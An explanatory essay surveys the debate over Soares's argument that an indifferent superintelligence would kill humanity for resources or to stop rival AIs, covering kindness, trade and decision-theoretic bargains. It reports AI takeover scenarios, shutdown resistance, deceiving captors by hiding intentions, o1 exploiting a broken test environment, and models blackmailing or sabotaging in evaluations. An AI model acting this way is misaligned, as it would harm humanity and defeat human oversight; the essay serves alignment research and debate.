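# Nate Soares's "But why would the AI kill us?" and the debate over death by indifference

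## Why would an AI that does not care about us kill us?

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans, and than humanity as a whole, at nearly every mental task. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will know how to give such a system the goals its makers intend. If its goals turn out different, it is "misaligned". People who first hear that a misaligned superintelligence might wipe out humanity often ask what it would have against us, and why it would bother to kill us even if it didn't love us.

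Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on this problem, addressed the question in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in April 2023. Soares (2023) argued that an AI indifferent to what happens to humans will kill them as a side effect of collecting energy and matter for its own goals, even if it is not hostile to them. The post collects old points and presents them as a dialogue with a doubter who keeps finding new reasons for hope.

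The comments turned into a long dispute, mainly with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought that sparing humanity would require so little of a superintelligence that a trace of care could be enough to make it do so. Soares replied that this was a different subject. He then added a sentence at the top of the post to limit it to an AI "truly indifferent to humanity (and sentient life more generally)". He also acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that this point alone does not show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires the claim that a misaligned AI is unlikely to care about humans at all. Soares believes that claim, but in the post he argues only that an indifferent AI would kill us.

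### Atoms and drives

Soares starts from a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms "for something else". The line seems to go back to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006) and published in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky, 2008). It appears in a passage about molecular nanotechnology, where Yudkowsky imagines an AI that acquires tiny self-copying machines within about a week and can then rearrange all the matter in the Solar System to suit its goal. The passage is mostly about power and speed, and Yudkowsky takes for granted that the AI would have a use for all that matter.

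An AI that does not care about us might hurt us to get resources, according to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AIs of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, protect their own existence and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In his standard example, a chess robot will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. More space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, told an audience in March 2008 that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the resource drive by saying that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better,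 then you should try to get more resources.

Two terms recur throughout the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever AI need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources and removing threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard paper on both. To weaken the intuition that clever minds must resemble ours, Bostrom points out that the brains of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are nearly identical and that their minds are close together in the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of the two theses he denied. The version that Caplan (2016) quotes restates the atoms line in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that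 could make paperclips from the same atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest of the orthogonality statement too full of jargon to judge.

Soares had worked on a mathematical version of this argument years before the post. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into n regions, with region i in state sᵢ. The agent's total utility is the sum U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and the agent is indifferent to a region when that region's term is constant. Resources gained in one region widen the choice of actions in the others. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that yields new resources and uses none up, though it may need some to start. The paper's example is building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them.

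If a strategy leaves the human region alone, and that region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy had left idle, adding the lunch cannot lower total utility. The agent's utility from the human region is constant, and the lunch takes nothing from the other regions. If the extra resources make a better action possible elsewhere, total utility rises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this will look trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro, and that real physics has no tidy borders between regions. The model still helps identify two assumptions. The first is that taking the resources yields at least as much as it uses. The second is that the agent's utility from the human region is exactly constant, and the proof fails if it varies even slightly.

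### The argument in steps

With the drives in place, the argument of the 2023 post goes like this.

1. The biosphere holds usable energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. An AI that burned it could think, design and launch space probes sooner, and so reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of range.
2. The Sun holds far more. If the AI surrounds it with a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of its light) or takes it apart, Earth freezes. Nobody's body need be of any use to the AI for this to kill them.
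3. The AI does not have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere. It can take both, provided that the biosphere gives more energy than it costs to collect.
4. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, with different goals. Killing the humans removes the danger.

Soares calls the outcome overdetermined, because the Sun, the fuel and the rival would each be enough. They are far from equally strong, though.

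The Solar System has enough material for a Dyson sphere, though one commenter objected that it does not. Mercury's mass, spread evenly over a sphere the size of its own orbit, comes to almost 8 kilograms per square metre, which is plenty for thin collectors. It is less certain that Earth would freeze. The collectors would have to release the energy they absorb as heat, and a shell inside Earth's orbit that radiated this heat evenly would send Earth about as much power as the Sun does now. But that power would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot use, so crops would fail even if Earth did not freeze.

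Another commenter disputed the idea that the AI can take both. Early on, it would have a limited number of machines, and stripping Antarctica of its life might never be worth the effort while it had better projects. The reply was that a shortage of machines is the sort of bottleneck a capable AI would fix first. That seems right in the long run, but the objection still means that "more energy than it costs" has to count the other things the machines could have been doing.

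### How much fuel is there?

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day. He warns that he has not done the calculation for years, but it is easy to redo.

Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants, nearly all of them on land, hold about 450 billion tonnes of it. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when burned, or about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon it contains. Sunlight at the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, or 16 megajoules per square metre a day.

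| Area | Energy in living matter, per square metre | Equivalent in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Land (plants only) | about 115 megajoules | about 7 days |
| Whole globe (all life) | about 41 megajoules | about 2.6 days |

The figure Soares remembered is about right for land but about four times too high for the planet as a whole. The land figure rises to about twelve days if solar panels convert a fifth of sunlight into electricity and power stations convert a third of the fuel's heat.

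The total energy matters more than the ratio. All life on Earth holds about 2 × 10²² joules, or about 35 years of humanity's present energy use. That would be valuable to an AI that has only Earth's power plants to work with, but the Sun, at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, emits the same amount in about 55 millionths of a second.

The fuel argument is strongest early in the AI's growth and becomes very weak once the collectors are running. A strictly indifferent AI would still take the fuel for the tiny gain, but any reason not to, however faint, would outweigh that gain. In his reply, Christiano called the biosphere's energy a rounding error and proposed a more ordinary cause of death, in which factories and power plants grow as fast as possible and wreck the climate as a by-product. He thought this was more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. It fits Soares's conditional well, since an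 AI that gives humans no weight has no reason to build more slowly for their sake.

### Guards, rivals and many AIs

The rival-superintelligence argument does not depend on energy. Soares adds in a footnote that taking humans apart sounds much easier than watching all of them indefinitely while clever people try to evade the surveillance.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely sided with Christiano in the comments, answered that several superintelligent police officers for every living human would not use much more energy than the humans' own metabolism. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if the guards used ten times that, they would need only about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

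Still, an AI that gives humans no weight would compare guarding them with killing them, and guarding them would take resources indefinitely, even if only a few. Shulman's point therefore does not refute the claim that such an AI would kill us, but it matters a great deal if an AI has even the slightest reason to prefer living humans.

Other commenters made what seems a better objection by naming options that might be easier than killing. The AI could seize the advanced chips or wreck human industry, and eight billion people without either would not build a superintelligence for a very long time. The commenter who suggested wrecking industry granted that most people would die anyway once the supply chains stopped. On this view, the threat that humans might build a rival is a reason for the AI to disarm them, and it becomes a reason to kill them mainly during the takeover, while the AI is still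 insecure and has few good alternatives.

Soares writes throughout of "the AI", but one reader doubted that a single system would end up in charge. One reply was that several AIs could divide the Sun and the biosphere among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiation. Another commenter noted that colonial powers fought one another constantly and that this did not save the people whose land they took. Those who agreed with the first reader replied that AIs can bargain with humans too, and that coordination is hard for everyone. Soares's argument concerns AIs that do not care about us, so their number hardly matters as long as all of them are indifferent. A single AI that cared about humans and held a share of the power could change the result. Christiano expected competition to make things worse, because a lead of a few days means little to a society of AIs as a whole but can decide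 a war between two of them, and an AI at war may take what humans need to live.

### A little sunlight

In September 2024 Yudkowsky returned to the Dyson sphere in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was responding to the claim that the Solar System is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. He had met this claim among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already attributed a version of it to Frank Tipler in 2015.

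Yudkowsky estimates how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up if it left a hole for Earth in its shell around the Sun. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR² on a sphere of area 4πd², where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, so Earth catches R²/4d² of the sunlight. With R at 6.37 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, that fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches his figure. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky ascribes to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, which Arnault does not send you.

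But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault does give eight-figure amounts to charity. Another put the total at about $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault spends money on what he wants, so whether he would spend $77 on a particular thing depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his having $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

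One reader noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift of cash. Another replied by imagining a much later AI that tells humanity every earlier model in the chain would like an Earth too, and asks what makes humans special. Arnault was a poor example because he may make readers think that the very rich usually spare a little, but the logical point still holds. The Solar System is so large that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, yet this only helps if something in the AI's goals already favours Earth.

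All of this assumes that the AI would try to take all of the Sun's energy rather than stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's short answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. His longer answer is that training on hard problems produces systems that "go hard". His example was OpenAI's o1. In a hacking test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the broken software and had it print the secret it was supposed to find. Training had rewarded reasoning that reached correct answers, and this also instilled habits like noticing errors and trying another approach. By late 2026 such persistence is ordinary, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take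 a skilled person a day or more.

Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any passion. One could build a version that wins and leaves its opponent a pawn or two, but it would not be simpler.

The o1 episode is evidence of tenacity within a task, but nothing in it suggests that the model had any further goal once it got its answer. A tenacious AI with a modest goal might well stop once it had enough. To argue that an AI would take all of the Sun's energy, Yudkowsky needs two more technical claims, which he states briefly and with some reluctance. First, an AI that aims only for "good enough" has no reason to avoid building a successor that aims for the maximum, since that would also be good enough. Second, if training leaves an AI with a hundred jumbled desires, probably at least one of them has no limit, so a little more energy always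 helps. He also needs only some superintelligence to be greedy, as long as the easygoing ones do not stop it. These arguments are plausible but much less grounded in evidence than the o1 example.

### The book's version

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case to a general audience in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online supplement to its fifth chapter reprints a parable that Soares wrote in 2023, in the section *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than…*. In the parable, two engineers chat while their text predictor trains. The predictor becomes superintelligent, burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently. It uses the energy for fast calculation and for probes that leave at close to the speed of light. When the probes reach other stars, they burn the young alien civilisations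 there too.

The argument follows the same steps as the post, except that the AI dismantles the Sun instead of building a shell around it. A shell could have a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth. Without the Sun, somebody would have to build an artificial light source for Earth and keep it running, so humans could no longer survive just because the AI left them alone.

The parable also has a better comparison than the one with Arnault. One engineer doubts that an AI would be so single-minded. The other answers that humans would look just as single-minded to a being that wanted only titanium cubes, since people would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never set one aside for cubes. An objection in Christiano's 2023 comment closely fits this example. Human societies already devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to odd aims, including respect for gods they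 don't believe in, and a few cubes would take less than that.

The AI in the parable also differs somewhat from the one in the post. It fills its galaxies with puppets, "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" that act out drives left over from its training, with nobody there to watch. This AI is not indifferent to everything human, but what it has kept of us takes a form that does no good for the people it burned.

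## Would a misaligned AI care about us a little?

An AI that gives humans no weight would kill them for even a tiny gain. But if the gain is small enough, an AI that cares about humans only slightly might give it up to let them live.

### What sparing humanity would cost

Christiano guessed in 2023 that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, mostly by saving time. He thought that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's industrial growth by closer to a month than a year. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100.

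Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave more detailed estimates in 2025. He imagined an AI that expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then carries on, even if that means boiling the oceans. He thought this would probably delay the AI by less than a month. Preserving Earth would delay it longer, because more of the early growth would have to happen in space, but he still expected this to take less than three years and use less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The option that used the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth, was to scan people's brains and keep only digital copies of their minds, called uploads.

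These guesses can be checked because cosmologists know roughly how fast galaxies are moving out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that the region we could still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or roughly three galaxies. The other rows below are scaled from his yearly figure.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
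|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | about 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | about 1 in 1 billion |

A month's delay falls within Christiano's range, but that range is wide. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could wait five years, while one willing to give up only a trillionth could wait less than two days, which leaves little time to shelter eight billion people. Greenblatt's figure for uploads looks too low for the same reason, unless the AI could scan everyone in about two days. He said in the comments that scanning people and sheltering them seem to require comparable delays.

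Beyond the delay, sparing humans would require the AI to give up almost nothing. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10²¹ or more, so the AI could leave humans a whole star and lose only a tiny fraction of the total. But all this assumes a patient AI, which values a galaxy it will reach in ten billion years as much as one nearby. An AI in a hurry, or at war with another AI, might lose a great deal from a month's delay.

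### Christiano's case for a trace of kindness

Christiano's argument that an AI might give up the resources needed to spare us starts with human kindness. He uses "kindness" narrowly to mean caring at least a little that whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want, and he measures it by the share of its resources that an agent would devote to them. People kill cows, but they do so because they get something substantial in return, and he thinks humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of powerless creatures.

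Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent confident that an AI's kindness would be less than one part in a trillion. He says humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, are at least a million times kinder than that. He doesn't see what could justify so much confidence that AIs will be so different.

He also expects an AI's preferences to form messily, and the more separate preferences it has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. Suppose an AI has n preferences, and each has an independent chance p of favouring the weak creatures that already exist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand preferences and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that comes to 63 percent. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one training process produces all the preferences, they may all leave us out for the same reason,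 and then having a thousand of them hardly raises the chance.

Training would also put little pressure on an AI to lose kindness this slight, since acting on it takes so few resources. Christiano concludes that whether an AI has any depends mostly on quirks of how minds form, which nobody understands well enough to be confident. He doesn't assume that the quirks will favour us. When sparing humans takes so little, a faint wish to see them dead would decide the outcome as easily as a faint wish to keep them alive.

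### Is niceness natural?

Soares argued in 2022 that niceness is unnatural. Our nicer ancestors presumably had more children because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. But an AI could be a good ally without caring about anybody, by building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merging completely with its allies.

Even if an AI did take on some of its partners' goals, it would still matter how much of them it took on, how long its patience lasted, what it counted as cheating and how power changed it. Soares thinks the human versions of these details depend on our ancestors' circumstances and on how our brains work. For example, we may model other people with the same machinery we use to model ourselves, which would help explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with a different design might have nothing that corresponds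 to pain, and the same training might then never give it empathy.

Soares's last argument is that an AI might lose its niceness when it examines its own goals. For example, it might notice that it is nice only when there is a smiling person in front of the camera, and see this as inconsistent. A human who noticed this might start caring about distant people too, but the AI might instead stop caring about the person in front of it. Soares grants that each of his specific examples is unlikely, but argues that small differences in how a mind resolves its inconsistencies can lead to very different behaviour.

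Yudkowsky had made a similar argument, listing about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand each other. Christiano replied that if ten separate accidents each made us a bit kinder, other minds will probably have helpful accidents of their own. When many causes add up, the total tends to vary less from one kind of mind to another, so a longer list makes it less likely that humans are a rare exception. Language models also have some obvious causes of kindness, since they learn to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and their developers reward them for treating people well.

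That seems a good answer to the claim that kindness took extraordinary luck, but it doesn't address Soares's point about reflection. Christiano found one argument that AIs would differ from humans compelling. Evolution shaped us while we were fairly dumb, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and enough further training might remove its kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

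### Kind in the wrong way

Even a fairly kind AI might be a disaster if Yudkowsky's older thesis, the fragility of value, is right. The thesis is that a future optimised for values slightly different from ours could lose nearly everything we value. In his best-known example, a mind that shares all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

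In 2023 Soares applied a related idea to cosmopolitan values, the wish for all sorts of minds to flourish, even very strange ones. He would count a future full of weird artificial minds having fun as a success. But he argued that an AI would not acquire such values automatically, since it has no more reason to want other minds to have fun than to want anything else humans want. Christiano thought this point was important and easy to defend, but he objected to what he saw as the essay's underlying suggestion that an AI would care so little about us that it would use us for atoms.

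Soares began his reply by conceding that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way". He called this trait "pseudokindness", because he thought "kindness" carried too much baggage, and argued that it was badly underdefined. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful wishers would survive. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. He thought that to get this right, the AI would need to give us something like what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer, which is only one of many things that "satisfying preferences" could mean.

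He also doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would also teach it friendship rather than give it what it asked for. For the same reason, he argued, an AI won't use even a trillionth of its resources on us if it would prefer to use them on something slightly different.

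Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help like this, and that if the creatures they are trying to help hate it, they try another way. He allowed that some utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might help humans in a way most humans would find as bad as murder, but he thought this was an unusual feature of utilitarians.

Soares replied that he had a different failure in mind, in which the creatures might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, because nobody had worked out where the steps were leading. He said that fulfilling people's wishes can easily wreck them if they are given power before wisdom.

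Christiano thought that this set the bar too high. In his view, the question was whether a helper would cause something the creatures considered as bad as death, and respecting their autonomy is normally enough to avoid that. Another commenter similarly argued that if you are afraid of ruining some aliens, you can leave them alone.

Christiano seems to have the stronger case about how humans behave. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, and accepted that Fridman would not slaughter them all to get out. Much of human ethics consists of limits on what we may do to others, even when we could make better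 use of what they have. But Christiano's argument requires that many other kinds of minds would arrive at the same limits, and Carlsmith does not claim this.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that even human kindness would last. A future mind might see "the preferences of existing weak agents" as a confused idea it had outgrown, much as we now see the gods of the harvest. An AI that still cared about something like humans might prefer an idealised version of them to the humans who existed. One reply was that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it expected to find horrifying. Habryka agreed that the AI would not find the change horrifying, but he expected that we would.

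By the end, Soares said the discussion had made it more plausible to him that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the chance of this at no less than one in a thousand, still far from Christiano's position.

### Peaches, apples and cruelty

A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 post challenged the inference that an AI that cares slightly about humans would use a small share of its resources on them. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having humans around but prefer what it could do with one more galaxy.

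By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or well over ten billion stars. The objection supposes that the AI values each galaxy equally, however many it already has, and also places some fixed value on humanity's survival. Such an AI will wait a month only if it values our survival more than it values those stars, however large the rest of the universe is. Another kind of AI might set aside a fixed share of whatever it owns for us, and a share of one in 60 billion would be enough for it to wait the month.

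Greenblatt replied that by "slight caring" he had always meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and that he would call the other kind a slight preference. He agreed that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare us. But he said that people often don't think that way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He gives roughly even odds that an AI would be kind in this way. The commenter accepted that humans care in this way but doubted that AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would do so.

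Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, worried that if an AI can pick up a trillionth of our concern for weak creatures, it might also pick up a trillionth of our enjoyment of an enemy's suffering, or of power over others. He thought he might prefer, for selfish reasons, that a misaligned AI simply kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want, and disputed only the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

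The argument from messy preferences makes complete indifference less likely, but it gives as much reason to expect cruelty as kindness, which weakens the case for hope. Training might still make kindness more likely, because developers reward models for kindness and try to train cruelty out of them.

### What trained models can tell us

In 2023 Soares thought that a chatbot's caring words were little evidence that it cared, since a system that has learned to predict human text will write what a caring person would write, whatever it wants. One objection is that developers also fine-tune chatbots, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, so these models do more than predict text. That is true, but it doesn't settle how far fine-tuning affects a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on.

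In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, studied this with fictional tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

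They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on near-copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on advice changed what the model did when it had to act for itself. This is some evidence against Soares, whose argument would lead one to expect a model to learn something narrower than its trainers intended.

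Other results are less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. This cut blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo those benefits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests.

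Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that one of Anthropic's latest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that continues, we will learn even less about a model's goals from what it writes.

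None of these tests measures how much a model would give up to keep humanity alive, which is what Christiano and Soares disagree about. They count how often a model misbehaves. A model might sometimes blackmail engineers and still give up a billionth of the universe to keep humanity alive, or never blackmail anyone and have no such preference. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem. Their models also had no chance to examine and rewrite their own goals, and Soares expects any kindness produced by training to be lost at that stage.

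## Could trade save us?

An AI that didn't care about humans might still keep them alive if it got something in return. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants.

### Ants, cows and hot dogs

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, thinks this answer is wrong about ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) lists jobs that ants could do for us, such as clearing buildup from pipes, chasing pests off crops and leaving our houses so that we don't have to kill them. We could get almost none of this by force. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would do well on $5 of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria in return, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay.

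An AI could talk to us, so that obstacle would be gone. But Grace grants that we may be worse off than ants in another way, because ants can do many things we can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything we can at some point. She suggests that AIs may become powerful before they can do all of it, which would leave humans with some niche uses for a while.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace. He says humans keep cows because we can't yet take a cow apart and build something more useful from the pieces. If people learn to grow meat in laboratories, the number of cows may collapse. The number of horses fell steeply after people got cars, and the horses that no longer do useful work are alive because some people like them. Soares argues that a capable enough AI would likewise stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading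 partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

Some people hope that trade would give an AI a reason to spare us. They cite the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

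| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

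But the law of comparative advantage only shows that both sides can gain from trading compared with leaving each other alone. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's farmland would save it two, Freedonia does better by taking the land, which is consistent with the law. The weaker side is safe only if the stronger side values what it produces at least as much as the resources needed to keep it alive. That wasn't true of horses, and it probably wouldn't be true of us. For trade to save us, humans would have to make something with Earth's sunlight that a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

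### Why would an AI keep a promise?

Before an AI takes over, humans might have something to trade. For example, they could agree to step aside if the AI promised to let them live. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its promise. Some people have hoped that decision theory would give it another reason to keep it.

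Their hope rests on logical decision theory, a family of theories about how an agent should choose. In these theories, the agent acts as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. Box A holds either $1 million or nothing, and box B holds $1,000. You may take just box A or both. A predictor has already put the million in box A if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

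Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Logical decision theory recommends taking only box A, because the predictor acted on a prediction of this very choice. If the predictor is right with probability p, then on average:

- taking box A alone gives you p × $1,000,000
- taking both gives you $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

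Taking box A alone is better when 2p is more than 1.001, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.05 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the predictor's action must depend at least slightly on what you will choose. If somebody fills box A without predicting anything, taking both boxes is also the right choice under logical decision theory.

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that follow logical decision theory and can predict each other will cooperate, since each one's move depends on the other's. Acausal trade is this kind of cooperation between agents that can't communicate, with each acting on a prediction of the other.

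In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argued that such agents are not friendly by nature and cooperate only when this gets them more of what they want. They defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on theirs. An agent would benefit from being good to rocks if most of the players it expects to meet would cooperate only with those who are, but Soares doubts that the universe is full of such players.

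### Humans as the rock

Soares's central claim is that an AI gains by repaying us for releasing it only if our choice to release it depended on whether it would repay. Imagine people who have an AI locked up and can't really read its mind. They guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will give them half the universe if they release it, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is a good deal. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same to them and meant to keep everything, and that AI would end up with twice as much as one that repaid them.

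Suppose an AI can give humans a share s of the universe in return for its release. Let d be the chance that they would have kept it locked up if it was not going to do so, and assume that otherwise they would have released it. An AI that gives them the share keeps 1 − s, while one that gives nothing has a 1 − d chance of getting out and keeping everything. Giving them the share is therefore better for the AI only if d is greater than s.

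For half the universe, d would have to be above 50 percent. The humans would need to see how the AI will make decisions in the distant future, when it is far smarter. Soares adds that an AI could leave parts of its mind unclear in a way that humans would attribute to ordinary complexity but another superintelligence could understand. It could then betray us and still trade with other superintelligences. If a rival company were about to release its own AI, the locked-up AI might make a deal with that AI instead, because that AI would ask for less than the humans did. The humans would also have to say what they wanted done with their half in terms the AI couldn't misread, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Soares suspects that anyone who could do all this could build an AI that helped us without any bargain.

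That seems right about a trade for half the universe. We don't understand AI minds nearly well enough, and companies racing each other are unlikely to wait until they do.

### Promises, threats and distant friends

Soares also rejects several fallback plans. In one, humans promise that if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use some of it to run many simulations of the AI's past and reward the copies that are generous too. The AI couldn't be sure whether it was the original or a copy. Soares answers that the AI would still get more paperclips by keeping everything. It would get one universe of paperclips, and the humans would never run any copies, whereas if it handed over half and the humans used 1 percent of the universe to reward it, it would get 0.51. The humans won't give back more than they received, so the number of copies makes no difference.

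Another plan targets an AI that cares only about its own sensations. In the few worlds where humans survive, they would run huge numbers of copies of it and give a low reward to every copy that betrayed them. Soares calls this a threat because the humans would spend resources to hurt the AI in order to change its behavior. Giving in to threats attracts more of them, so he expects an AI that follows logical decision theory to refuse. He also argues that the threat could work only if the humans would carry it out even when they knew that doing so was useless. He presents this as a fairly confident guess.

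Humans who survive elsewhere might also trade for our lives. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently, and humans may solve alignment in some of them. Those humans could fill part of their universe with paperclips in exchange. In the comments on the 2022 post, Soares guessed that they would rather spend those resources on good lives in their own branch. They would also struggle to work out whether the AI that killed us wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. But he allowed that such trades might get humans "an asteroid in lots of places".

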